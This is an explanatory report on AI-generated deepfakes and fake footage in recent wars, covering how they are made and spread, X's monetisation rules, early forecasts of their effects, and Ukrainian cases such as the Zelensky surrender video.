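# Generative AI in wartime deception, and how well its effects were forecast

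## How are AI fakes of war made and spread, and what would it mean for them to work?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, governments, their supporters, pranksters and people who earn money from views have used it to fabricate evidence of war, such as speeches and missile strikes that never happened. These fakes have appeared in the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, the fighting between India and Pakistan, and the wars between Iran, Israel and the United States. Analysts had warned of them for years beforehand. How much they have mattered is still disputed.

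One video from the third day of the 2026 Iran war has most of the features that recur in other cases. On 2 March 2026 an account on X (formerly Twitter) posted footage of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, the world's tallest building, on fire, with a caption that began "We fired 1,800 missiles at the Burj Khalifa." The account used the name of Mojtaba Khamenei, who was Iran's supreme leader by April, but its handle was @MojtabaSpoof. Tereszcuk (2026), in *Fact Check*, ran an image from the post through a detection tool, which rated it 99.9% likely to be AI-made, and found Reuters photographs showing the tower undamaged. But Iran really was firing on the United Arab Emirates, there had been explosions near the tower, and an attack on 28 February had damaged Dubai's Burj Al Arab hotel.

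The post had more than 800,000 views when Anand examined it for the Indian news site The Quint in *This Video of Fire Engulfing the Burj Khalifa in United Arab Emirates*. Other accounts copied it. Thai PBS's *Video claiming Iranian 1,800-rocket attack on Dubai’s Burj Khalifa is AI‑generated* describes one copy whose caption began "Iran fired" instead of the original's "We fired". The change turned what looks like mockery into a war report, and the copy drew 50,000 views and 59 reactions. Nobody measured how many of those viewers thought the tower was burning.

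### Four terms

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows something that did not happen and passes for a real recording. The same file can pass for real when one account posts it and not when another does, as happened with the Burj Khalifa clip. Requiring that a fake pass for real also excludes much wartime AI output. Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) describes Lego-style animations that the Iranian side used to mock President Trump. They are propaganda, but no one takes them for recordings.

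Recycled footage is real or video-game imagery presented with a false time, place or description, and it requires no AI. It was the standard form of visual deception in war long before 2022. According to 404 Media (2026), the same three clips from the military simulation game Arma 3 circulated at the outbreak of every new conflict for a decade, and Pakistan's government once shared footage from the game.

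An information operation is an organised effort to influence what an audience believes or does, whether or not the content is false. The White House videos that cut real footage of strikes on Iran together with scenes from *Top Gun* and *Braveheart* are an example, even though none of the footage was fabricated. A deepfake that one person makes as a joke is not an information operation, however many people see it.

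### What the tools make

The oldest of these techniques imitates a particular person's face or voice. The BBC's *AI* (2023) reconstructed a case from Sudan, where an anonymous TikTok channel began posting "leaked recordings" of Omar al-Bashir, the president the army overthrew in 2019, in late August 2023. Bashir was reportedly very ill and had not appeared in public for a year, so few people could contradict the clips. A user on X noticed that one of them matched a Facebook broadcast a Sudanese political commentator had made two days earlier. The voices differed, but the words were the same, and the two recordings stayed in perfect sync when the BBC played them together. This suggests the clip was made with voice conversion, in which software changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words and pauses. The BBC traced at least four more clips to the same commentator's broadcasts and found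 no evidence that he was involved.

Invented battle video is newer. The user describes a scene, and an AI tool generates footage of it, often with sound. A BBC Verify report that MyJoyOnline republished in 2026 lists Google's Veo, OpenAI's Sora, the Chinese app Seedance and Grok, the chatbot built into X, among the popular tools. It found one fake of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts. The same report calls fabricated satellite imagery a new feature of the Iran war. BBC Verify authenticated videos showing that Iran struck the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain on the first day of the war. The next day the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, shared a satellite picture that appeared to show extensive damage there. Google's watermark detector indicated that a Google AI tool had made or edited the picture, and three parked vehicles were in exactly the same positions as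 in a public satellite image from February 2025. Such pictures look authoritative because they seem to come from a satellite, and most viewers cannot check them. Checking became harder during the war because commercial satellite firms restricted their imagery of the region.

Language models, another of the main tools, write posts, comments and articles in bulk and in many languages. Their use is probably underreported, because fact-checkers mostly examine pictures and recordings, and short texts carry few traces of how they were made.

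AI fakes of war became much more convincing and much cheaper to make between 2022 and 2026. The best-known early wartime deepfake, the March 2022 video of President Zelensky appearing to tell Ukrainians to surrender, was crude. Two years later, the voices in Sudanese deepfakes were still poor. In African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan*, Mohamed Sabry, an AI researcher at Dublin City University, says even inexperienced listeners noticed their robotic tone, which he attributes to a shortage of training data in Sudanese dialects. In March 2026 Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that the barrier to making convincing fake footage of conflict had "essentially collapsed", and that work which once needed professional video production took minutes. Henry Ajder, a specialist in generative AI, said in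 the same report that the tools had never been so available, so easy or so cheap to use. Neither gave a figure for the fall in cost.

### Who spreads them, and who pays

States sometimes post fakes openly, as the Tehran Times did. Others work through accounts that hide their origin. Misbar (2025), an Arabic fact-checking organisation, reported a network of fake accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok that mixed stolen photographs of Somali women with AI-generated images. The accounts praised the United Arab Emirates and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, and Misbar says the Emirates allegedly ran them. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan’s “fake-female” online army boosts RSF messaging, security source says* (2026) reports a pro-RSF network of more than 3,000 accounts, citing one security source. Attribution in this field often rests on similarly weak evidence. In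 the Bashir case, the BBC could not establish who benefited or who was responsible.

Partisans can spread fakes without being told to. AAP FactCheck's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) gives the example of Maram Susli, a commentator based in Australia, who posted a video of a burning building and claimed it showed the CIA's headquarters in Dubai after an Iranian strike. AAP FactCheck rated the material it examined false, as some was AI-made and some was old or unrelated.

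Other people post for money. From 2023 until September 2026, X's Creator Revenue Sharing programme paid account holders according to the reactions and impressions their posts drew, where an impression is one showing of a post on one screen. Graham told BBC Verify that to qualify, a user needed a paid subscription and five million impressions in three months. X does not publish the rate, but he estimated it at eight to twelve dollars per million impressions among verified users, most of whom are paying subscribers.

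Graham's estimate implies that views earn little, though he called viral AI content "a money printer" for those already in the scheme. At that rate, the 800,000 views of the Burj Khalifa post would have earned less than ten dollars even if every one had come from a verified user, and a clip with 20 million such views would have earned between $160 and $240. The business makes sense only in volume, which generative AI makes easier to produce. Victoire Rio, of the technology policy group What To Fix, told BBC Verify that the path from the generator to social media "can now be almost fully automated". A person who posts dozens of clips a day at almost no cost needs only a few of them to spread.

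X's recommendation system helps fakes find an audience. Like other large platforms, X shows people posts from strangers as well as from accounts they follow, and ranks them partly by how likely each is to hold attention or provoke a response. Footage of a burning skyscraper does both. Demand for news is also unusually high when a war begins. Brookings (2026), the Washington research institute, notes that the public wants news of the fighting before credible reports arrive, and false posts fill the gap. Some users asked Grok whether the Tel Aviv video was real, and in many cases it wrongly answered that it was.

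On 3 March 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that anyone who posted AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing it would lose revenue sharing for 90 days, and permanently after a further offence. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* calls it the platform's first rule to require any AI disclosure. Posts that broke the rule stayed up. The rule also depended on two weak signals, metadata and Community Notes. Metadata is hidden information that some AI tools write into a file. Bier said that several fake war videos carried such data from Sora, according to BOOM (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, but anyone can strip it out. Community Notes are corrections written by volunteers on X, and few become public because raters with differing views must first agree that a note helps. Bier also said that 99% of the accounts spreading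 such videos were trying to "game monetization". Outsiders cannot test the figure, because X does not disclose how many accounts the programme paid and did not answer BBC Verify's questions about it.

X closed the programme six months later. Its head of creators, Allegra Jacchia, said the incentives had become "misaligned". *New rules revealed* (Pavithran, 2026) gives 7 September as the last day on which creators could accrue earnings. The replacement, Original Content Rewards, still pays by impressions, but only for work that the poster created or substantially added to. Pavithran gives the entry threshold as five million organic impressions in three months, while Ammon News' *X replaces ‘misaligned’ revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards* (2026), reprinting the technology site TechCrunch, gives it as 500,000 impressions from verified users on the Home timeline in 90 days.

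X's new terms affect recycled footage more than deepfakes. A clip copied from an old war earns nothing, but a battle the poster generated with AI is original in the narrow sense, so only the separate rule on undisclosed AI conflict video could stop it from earning money. *X launches new bonus program for video creators* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that X was also offering invited users cash for videos, which gives them another reason to post.

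### From making to acting

A fake can affect a war in the way critics fear only if someone makes it, people see it, some of them believe it, and some of those believers act differently as a result. Each step has its own kind of evidence, and much of the confusion about wartime deepfakes comes from using evidence for one step to support a claim about the next.

The existence of a fake is the easiest thing to prove, but it is little evidence of reach, meaning how many people saw the fake or how many views it got. Fact-checkers mostly examine fakes that have already spread, so their archives leave out the many that nobody watched. The typical fake is probably seen far less than the typical debunked one.

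A fake's view count doesn't show how many people believed it, because it includes repeat views and views by people who were laughing at the clip or checking it in order to debunk it. African Arguments describes an altered video in which the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, sings a song written in support of his enemy, the army. Thousands saw it and, by that account, understood that it was a joke. Sharing a fake doesn't prove belief either. In March 2024 a fake recording of Sudan's army chief ordering the killing of civilians drew 230,000 views, and well-known Sudanese politicians shared it. They may have believed it, or they may equally have wanted others to believe it.

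Alexios Mantzarlis, who founded the investigations outlet Indicator, told the Reuters Institute that the distinction may matter less than it seems, because people scroll quickly and an AI image stays at the back of the mind "whether it is realistic or not". He is an experienced fact-checker and could be right, but testing his claim requires comparing what people believe after seeing the content with what similar people who did not see it believe.

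Action is the hardest step to interpret, because people can act on a fake without believing it. The National's *UAE arrests 35 people for publishing misleading videos amid Iran attacks* (2026) reports that the Emirati authorities sent 35 people for expedited trial. Some of the videos showed real interceptions by air defences, and others were AI-made scenes of explosions and strikes on landmarks. The fakes led to arrests, but the officials who ordered the arrests knew that those scenes were false. Conversely, a man in Sydney may believe that the Burj Khalifa burned and do nothing that a government would notice.

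Whether a fake "worked" therefore depends on what its maker wanted. For someone paid per view, it has worked once enough people have seen it. If Brookings is right that the Iranian government aims to wear down American support for the war, viewers of its fakes would have to believe the damage was real, or at least grow less confident of success, and then put pressure on their leaders. Obai Alsadig made a fake recording of RSF and civilian politicians plotting a coup, and told African Arguments that he wanted to show how easy it was to make one. Journalists and Sudan's national television then shared it, and it ended up deceiving people. Fakes can also have an effect without people believing any particular one, by leading them to dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made, which is known as the liar's dividend.

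The strongest claim is that a fake had a decisive effect, meaning it caused a change in a battle, a government's choice or the outcome of a war that would not have happened otherwise. A weaker claim is that it had a marginal effect, meaning AI added harm beyond what the same actor could have done with older methods. The right comparison for that claim is with those Arma 3 clips, not with having no fake at all. Very few of the documented cases include any measurement of belief or action, so we don't know whether most fakes succeeded or failed at the last two steps.

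### The conflicts

The tools available to the public differed sharply from one war to the next, so a fake from 2022 is poor evidence of what fakes can do in 2026.

| Conflict | Dates | What public AI tools could make at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | Full-scale war since 24 February 2022 | Face swaps and cloned voices, with effort |
| Sudan | Since April 2023 | Still images, cloned voices, fluent text |
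| Israel and Hamas in Gaza | From 7 October 2023; ceasefire in October 2025 | Much the same, with better images |
| India and Pakistan | 7–10 May 2025 | Short video clips from a written description |
| Iran and Israel, with US strikes | 13–24 June 2025 | Short realistic clips with matching sound |
| Iran against the US and Israel | Since 28 February 2026; ceasefire from 8 April, fighting again by 8 July | Realistic battle video and altered satellite images, in minutes |

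## What did forecasters say deepfakes would do in war?

Researchers, lawyers and security officials began publishing warnings about deepfakes in 2018, four years before the first high-profile deepfake appeared in a war. These warnings were misuse forecasts, or predictions that people will use a technology to cause a particular harm. Such forecasts are easiest to judge when they include a date, the size of the harm and a way to test whether they came true, but few of these warnings included all three.

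Forecasters also made different claims. The weakest was that fakes would occur. Others were that fakes would be numerous, that people would believe them, that a single fake would decide an election or a war, and that the existence of fakes would destroy trust in real evidence.

### The early scenarios

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed how people might abuse AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. In one of their scenarios, someone makes highly realistic videos of state leaders appearing to make inflammatory comments. In another, which they called a denial-of-information attack, bots flood the places where people look for news with false or merely distracting material, so real information becomes hard to find. They gave no probability for either scenario. They argued more generally that attacks become cheaper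 once software does work that used to need skilled people, so more actors can mount them, more often and against more targets.

*Deep Fakes*, by the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018), was the fullest early account of what deepfakes might do in war. It appeared as a draft in July 2018 and in the California Law Review in 2019. The most obvious military use it described was deceiving the enemy, which Chesney and Citron treated as a continuation of old practice. Their example was Operation Bodyguard, in which the Allies misled Germany about where the D-Day landings would take place. They expected every side to both use deepfakes this way and suffer from them.

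Forecasters thought deepfakes might matter more where an army operates among civilians, as American forces did in Iraq and Afghanistan. The two sides in such wars already made competing claims about civilian casualties, sometimes with falsified evidence. A fake video of American soldiers killing local people and insulting Islam might help the enemy recruit. It might also provoke civilians, or a soldier or police officer of the host country, to attack nearby Americans.

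The third way Chesney and Citron thought deepfakes could do harm was through diplomacy. Their main worry was how the public would react. If enough people believed that a foreign leader had said something outrageous, their government might no longer be able to compromise. Chesney and Citron did not expect a capable intelligence agency to start a war over a doubtful recording, because such agencies are good at deciding how much weight to give one. They argued that a fake does most damage at a "decisional chokepoint", a short period in which someone must make a choice that is hard to reverse, such as a summit meeting or the last day before an election.

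### Eight uses in war

*Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, January 2023) began with a real case, the Zelensky surrender video, and listed eight ways states and armed groups might use deepfakes in a conflict.

Byman and colleagues based their view of the technology partly on TREAD, a research tool from Northwestern University. It needs a 15-to-20-minute video of one person speaking, plus a headshot and an audio recording of the target. After several hours of training, it can make the target appear to say whatever the speaker says. In a demonstration, it made a dead Islamic State leader appear to say words that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, had spoken in a real video. The computers needed might cost no more than $10,000, and they concluded that the intelligence agencies of virtually any country could do the same with little difficulty.

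| Predicted use | What the fake would do | Example they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimising war and uprisings | "Reveal" an enemy's invasion plan, so that striking first looks justified, or supply an outrage that rallies rebels | In 1939 SS men in Polish uniforms seized a radio station to give Germany a pretext for invading Poland |
| Falsifying orders | Show a commander telling troops to surrender, retreat or launch chemical weapons that do not exist | The Zelensky video |
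| Sowing confusion | Lead soldiers to ignore real orders as possible fakes, or to flee because an enemy flag seems to fly over their city | A stilted address by Gabon's president, possibly a deepfake, which preceded an attempted coup |
| Dividing the ranks | Show leaders insulting their own soldiers, laughing at the dead or calling the war lost | None |
| Undermining popular support | Show troops looting, running away or abusing the people they claim to defend | None |
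| Polarising societies | Show, for instance, white police officers shouting racial slurs as they shoot unarmed Black men | Russia's use of fake news to raise tension over Black Lives Matter rallies |
| Dividing allies | Show leaders mocking an ally or its casualties | KGB forgeries of US plans to use nuclear weapons on the territory of NATO members |
| Discrediting leaders | Show a leader making racist remarks or sneering at casualties | A video from Myanmar, possibly a deepfake, in which a former minister says he bribed Aung San Suu Kyi |

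Most of the examples involve no AI, and only the Zelensky video was certainly a deepfake. Byman and colleagues acknowledged that Gabon's president may have just been ill. The coup attempt there may have come from uncertainty about whether the recording was real, not from a fake. The list is best read as a set of old deceptions that deepfakes might make easier. It gives no dates or frequencies, so no later event could strictly prove it wrong.

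Byman and colleagues also expected modest results. They wrote that these tactics "can and often will fail", and that even deepfakes that people believe "will rarely be magic policy bullets". They thought some would be clumsy, as the Zelensky video was, and that audiences would grow more sceptical as they heard more about deepfakes. They also noted, drawing on Thomas Rid's history of influence operations, that such operations had always had mixed results.

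They did think that a fake could do harm after its target had exposed it. During the Cold War, US intelligence sent several customers of the East German trade ministry forged letters from the ministry, saying that economic problems prevented it from taking orders. The ministry didn't know who had received the forgeries, so it had to write to all its customers to denounce them. Its letters confused many more customers and damaged its reputation.

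Byman and colleagues were bolder in some places. They wrote that deepfakes would make disinformation of this kind "much more powerful", but gave no evidence for the size of the added effect. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their warning that deepfakes will often fail.

### How soon, and how many

The safest forecast was that people would use deepfakes in conflicts, and those who made it were confident. Chesney and Citron wrote that deepfakes were "certain to be used" to make claims about civilian casualties more credible. Byman and colleagues thought that security and intelligence officials would "inevitably" use them.

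On 10 March 2021, the FBI's Cyber Division warned private companies that hostile actors "almost certainly will leverage synthetic content" in hacking and foreign propaganda within 12 to 18 months, as Sewell (2021) reported in *FBI Warns That Deepfakes Will Be Used Increasingly in Foreign Influence Operations*. The Zelensky video appeared in March 2022, before that period ended in September, so the forecast came true. But it was easy to satisfy, because almost any use of synthetic content by a hostile actor would have counted, however few people saw it.

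Forecasters could underestimate how quickly deepfake tools would become easy to use. The Outline reported that when face-swapping software first appeared, an expert thought a user-friendly version might follow within a year or two. A coder on Reddit built one in two months.

Forecasters disagreed more about how much deceptive material AI would produce. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) argued that AI would increase the supply of written propaganda. The report was a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University, and drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues expected cheaper writing to attract more propagandists, make hired firms more important and allow larger campaigns. They also expected AI to help propagandists write convincingly for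 cultures they did not know well. Investigators often catch campaigns because many accounts paste the same text, which a language model can avoid by wording every post differently.

Goldstein and colleagues expressed "high confidence" only in the modest claim that language models would be useful for influence operations, and said that the exact nature of the use was unclear. Among the unknowns they named was when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT a few weeks before the report appeared in January 2023. In their analysis, a propagandist needs a model to exist, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that the message affects. They said much less about how far AI would help with the last two.

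Tim Hwang, a former Google policy lead who directed the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, made the most detailed case against alarm. In *Deepfakes*, a forecast for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Hwang (2020) accepted that the number of deepfakes would grow but argued that common ones would become less dangerous as they spread, because they would be the easiest to detect. A detector is a machine-learning system that needs many examples of the fakes it is meant to catch, and a popular app produces those examples in bulk. Detectors perform poorly on fakes made by methods missing from their training data.

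Hwang concluded that the real danger was a small number of sophisticated fakes from well-resourced organisations, which might build their own models and hold the fakes back until a crucial moment. In a July 2020 assessment for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he repeated that crude fakes could be kept "largely at bay". He added that even sophisticated actors would face limits, because they must avoid attribution, spend time on training and find enough data about their target.

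His forecast depended on two limits of the deepfake software of 2020. It needed extensive recordings of its subject, so in his words it could not simulate "anyone and anything", and a human still had to write the script and choose the setting. The 2026 tools, which can depict an invented missile strike from a written description, have neither limit. In his argument about detection, he also assumes that platforms run good detectors and act on the results. He says little about clips that spread widely in the hours before anyone checks them.

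### The bets on elections

The clearest tests of deepfake forecasts concerned American elections. In 2018 a group of AI researchers bet cocktails on whether, by the end of the year, a deepfake of a political candidate would pass two million views before it was debunked. This was a good forecast to test because its terms were specific enough for outsiders to check.

No such video appeared, so those who had bet against it won. In Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* (December 2018), Hwang wrote that the technology had not appeared in the midterm elections. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* reached a compatible but weaker conclusion, finding no credible evidence that deepfakes had any impact.

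Hwang then made his own bet that deepfakes would not appear significantly in the 2020 elections either. He won that bet too, although "significant" is open to interpretation. A commentary written during the campaign and excerpted on CSET's website said that many people had predicted a leading role for deepfake videos, but that they had so far made "little more than a cameo". Helmus (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, noted that some commentators had been confident that a deepfake would upend the 2020 election, but that the deepfakes had not appeared.

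These results support the sceptics about the period up to 2020, when making a good deepfake took expertise and expensive hardware, but they are weaker evidence about later years. Hwang himself wrote in 2018 that costs would probably fall until deepfakes became practical for propagandists on a budget, though he thought other causes of disinformation would still matter more. None of the forecasts about war had both a deadline and a number, so they cannot be scored in the same way.

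### Whether people would believe them

Chesney and Citron expected deepfakes to spread because people pass on what others seem to believe, pay special attention to bad or surprising news, and mix online with those who agree with them. The two cited research on 126,000 news stories on Twitter, which found that users were 70% more likely to retweet falsehoods than accurate news. This is good evidence about sharing, but it doesn't show whether users believed what they retweeted.

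Chesney and Citron also described a real but crude case. In 2018 someone altered an image of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting in Florida, so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. They said many people believed it but gave no measurement. They thought the harm was limited because the original was easy to find, journalists were already paying attention, and the fakes were poor. Better technology removes only the last of these limits.

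The sceptics mainly argued that falsehoods had never needed realism to work. Hwang wrote in 2018 that "propagandists are pragmatists" who want the most disinformation for the least money, and that a Photoshop job or a false caption often serves them well enough. His example was a sped-up video, shared by the White House, that seemed to show a CNN reporter assaulting an intern. *Deception & Trust*, from the Washington think tank R Street, similarly argues that the quality of a medium plays a diminished role in whether people find it believable. R Street's *Testimony on Deepfakes before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* said that deepfakes were not an altogether new problem and that society would adapt on its own, as it had to earlier technologies.

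*Trust Your Eyes?*, a policy brief from CSIS, another Washington institute, describes a video that circulated on WhatsApp in India in June 2018. It seemed to show child kidnappers, and eight people died in the riots that followed. The clip was real footage from a Pakistani child safety campaign with a false description. The case shows that a misleading video can get people killed, but the deception needed no AI, which leaves open how much worse a deepfake would have been.

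Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier applied this kind of reasoning to generative AI in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argued that demand and distribution, not supply, limit misinformation. Falsehoods were already abundant and most people saw few of them, so producing more would change little unless demand grew or distribution improved. The argument is strong for ordinary politics, but the first days of a war are a harder case because demand and distribution then both favour dramatic footage.

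The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a realistic fake recording persuades people who would have doubted a false caption. In a 2020 forecast, Hwang called this unclear and asked for research on it. Neither side had much experimental evidence at the time.

### Whether one would decide a war

Chesney and Citron came closest to forecasting a decisive effect, but they were writing about elections. They wrote that attempts to sway a vote, if executed and timed well enough, "are bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". They had in mind Russia's operation against Emmanuel Macron in the 2017 French presidential election, in which hackers released stolen documents together with altered ones. It failed because the attackers left traces, released the material too early and had nothing scandalous enough, and because Macron's team had planted false documents to confuse them. Chesney and Citron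 thought the operation might have gone differently with a shocking video released as the polls opened.

They were more careful about war. They wrote that deepfakes "may prove to have special impact" on civilian opinion, and that these effects "can matter a great deal in the long term". Byman and colleagues described how a fake might provide a pretext for war or cause a defence to collapse, but did not predict that either would happen. Neither did Goldstein and colleagues or Hwang. All of these forecasters said only that a deepfake could decide a war, and because they gave no probabilities, a decade without such a case would not refute them.

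Chesney and Citron used the same precedent as Byman and colleagues, the 2017 Gulf crisis, which involved a forgery in ordinary text. Hackers planted false quotations from Qatar's emir on a Qatari news site, and several neighbouring states began a confrontation with Qatar. Byman and colleagues wrote that the confrontation followed the hack, and listed the hack among false pretexts for conflict. Chesney and Citron said only that it "might have" fuelled the crisis. If the neighbours wanted a confrontation anyway, the quotations gave them an excuse but did not cause it.

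### Whether people would stop trusting real evidence

Chesney and Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend", thought the dividend would grow "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes", since people who know that video can be faked have a reason to doubt any video. They also expected news organisations to hesitate before reporting real events, for fear that the footage was fake.

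Byman and colleagues applied the idea to armies. A soldier who has heard that orders may be fake might delay following a real one, which they called a mirror image of obeying a false order. They also made the most extreme prediction in any of these works. As deepfakes improve, they wrote, people will find it easier to dismiss authentic information, "ultimately making the notion of democratic deliberation untenable". They gave no date for this and no way to tell whether it had happened. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had said only that such uses of AI "may" undermine democracies' ability to sustain truthful debate.

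Optimists and pessimists both expected awareness of deepfakes to make people more skeptical. Hwang argued in 2018 that press coverage of deepfakes protects the public by putting it on notice. Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the Conflict Studies Research Centre in Britain, went further. *All's Clear for Deepfakes: Think Again*, a reply to both men published by Stanford CIS, describes his view that deepfakes were "the dog that never barked" because the threat was so familiar that nobody would be fooled by one. But if familiarity makes people doubt fakes, it may make them doubt real recordings too. Whether warnings do more good than harm therefore depends on whether people get better at telling the two apart or just become more suspicious of everything. Hwang's 2020 forecast listed as an open question whether knowing about deepfakes makes a person less willing to believe media in general,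 and by how much.

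## What did AI fakes do in the war in Ukraine?

On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's government tried to protect people from deepfakes by warning them to expect a fake video of President Zelensky announcing surrender. The video appeared two weeks later and failed. Russian operations have since moved from single fakes of leaders towards material made in bulk. By 2026, Russian army units were using AI to fake evidence of their own advances.

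### The surrender video

Prebunking means warning an audience about a likely falsehood before it appears, and Ukraine's warning was unusually specific. KGW's *Ukraine warns Russia may deploy 'deepfake' of Zelenskyy surrendering* attributes the warning to a government agency, the Center for Strategic Communications and Information Security, which posted it on Facebook. The Decoder dates the post to 2 March. The army's Land Forces published a similar warning that day. The Institute of Mass Information's *Russia will use deep-fake about Ukraine's capitulation* (2022) reports that on 3 March another state body, the Center for Countering Disinformation, asked people to imagine seeing and hearing Zelensky surrender on television.

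Military intelligence took a lighter tone, saying that the video would aim to make troops surrender and that Ukrainians had "already stocked up on popcorn" to watch it (Balachuk 2022, in *Intelligence*). The agency also explained how face-swapping works and described how its staff had put their own faces into film clips.

On 16 March hackers broke into the systems of Ukraine 24, a national television channel, and changed the scrolling text on its live broadcast to say that Zelensky had fled Kyiv and that Ukrainians should give up their weapons. Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022) reports that the deepfake video, about a minute long, appeared briefly on the channel's website. Television viewers therefore got the message as text, and the deepfake spread mainly through social media.

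Byman and colleagues date the video to 2 March, but this appears to be a mistake. Holroyd and Olorunselu (2022), in *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war*, reported it on 16 March as that day's news, and the press coverage that Byman and colleagues cite dates from 17 March. The Facebook warning came on 2 March. The order matters because a warning only counts as prebunking if it comes before the fake.

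The Zelenskyy deepfake was poor. Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*, described the president's head on a pale, motionless body. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) noted that the head was the wrong size, and viewers noticed the accent was off. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a BBC journalist who checks such footage, ranked it among the worst deepfakes he had seen. Hetzner and Kahn thought only a few dozen people in the world might be able to make a convincing one, a much higher bar than Byman and colleagues set ten months later.

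Zelensky answered the same day with a video on his own channels, saying Ukraine was defending its land and would not lay down its arms. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the fake, though Twitter allowed copies that people posted to expose it. Accounts on VKontakte, a Russian social network, amplified the fake's message. One copy on Twitter had more than 120,000 views, and KHOU put the total for all versions in the hundreds of thousands.

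There is no known case of a Ukrainian soldier surrendering because of the video. The only claim to the contrary came from the Russian side. *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024), a review by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels admitted the video was fake but boasted that it had still made some troops give up. DFRLab cites no evidence for the boast, and the channels had an obvious reason to make it.

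It is harder to say why the video failed. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group that works on video evidence, noted that it was badly made, that the government had warned people about it, and that the president was free to deny it within hours. Nobody compared Ukrainians who had seen the warning with those who had not, so the warning's effect is unknown. Officials had also warned of a fake almost indistinguishable from a real recording, but ordinary viewers could spot this one. No one has tested whether the same warning would protect people from a good fake.

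The warning may also have done harm. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that people would wonder whether the president's next real address was genuine. The psychologist John Twomey and colleagues later analysed tweets from 2022 and found some that called real footage of the war a deepfake. After Zelensky filmed himself on 12 December 2025 beside the sign at the entrance to Kupiansk, a front-line city, the Russian state news agency TASS circulated the claim that the footage was either pre-recorded or a deepfake. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads fakes about Zelensky’s visit to Kupiansk* traced the claim to a former Ukrainian security officer working with Russia, who offered no evidence.

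### Fakes of Putin and Zaluzhny

A deepfake of President Putin announcing Russia's surrender appeared on the same day as the Zelensky video, apparently in retaliation. One copy drew more than 50,000 views on Twitter. On 5 June 2023, radio stations in the Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov regions, near the Ukrainian border, broadcast a fake speech in what was probably an AI-generated copy of Putin's voice, according to The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023). The fake Putin said that Ukrainian forces had attacked three Russian regions, asked the people there to evacuate deeper into Russia and declared a full mobilisation. Semafor reported that television stations carried the speech as a video. Radio Mir, one of the broadcasters, said the hack lasted about 40 minutes, according to DW.

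This fake broadcast had several advantages over the Zelensky video. It came through channels that people normally trust, nobody had warned them about it, and it matched events. Ukraine was attacking in the south and east, shells were falling on Belgorod, and some residents had already left. The Kremlin confirmed the hack, and regional officials told people there was no reason for concern. The Moscow Times reported no flight or panic. Even a rise in departures that week would have been poor evidence that anyone believed the broadcast, because people were already leaving to escape the shelling. The hackers remain unidentified.

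The fakes of General Valerii Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, were aimed at a real rift in Ukraine's leadership. On the evening of 7 November 2023, a member of parliament wrote on Facebook that the defence minister had asked Zelensky to dismiss Zaluzhny, but deleted the post 20 minutes later and called it a mistake. At 8:33 that evening, Kyiv Post reports, a Russian Telegram channel called Radio Trukha posted a video of Zaluzhny accusing Zelensky of killing his aide and urging soldiers to leave their positions and march on Kyiv. A second fake appeared at 2:16 the next morning, in which the fake Zaluzhny complained that the media had, as expected, called his first appeal a deepfake.

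Ukrainian officials saw the videos as an attempt to split the army from the government. In RBC-Ukraine's *Deepfakes with Ukraine's army chief* (2023), a military intelligence spokesman said the ultimate aim was to demoralise society. But according to StopFake, the channel that posted the first video said in its description that it also published humour, and awkward gestures gave the fakes away. No troops marched in response to the videos. When reports of Zaluzhny's dismissal spread in early 2024, another fake repeated the call to seize power. RBC-Ukraine reported that its makers had taken his real Armed Forces Day address, changed the colours and blurred the background.

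The only fake in this group known to have fooled its targets was shown in a private video call. Hackers used doctored footage to pose as former president Petro Poroshenko on a call with members of the International Legion, Ukraine's unit of foreign volunteers. They blamed a poor connection for the flaws in the picture, got the volunteers to agree with inflammatory comments about Zelensky, and released the recording. This may have worked when the public videos did not because the volunteers had no crowd of sceptical viewers to point out the errors.

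### From single fakes to volume

DFRLab concluded in 2024 that AI could not yet outperform older methods in Russian operations, and that the altered videos had not fooled a broad audience. In one clip staged without AI, actors in Ukrainian uniforms appeared to shoot at a woman and child. Researchers established that the actors had filmed it in Russian-occupied territory.

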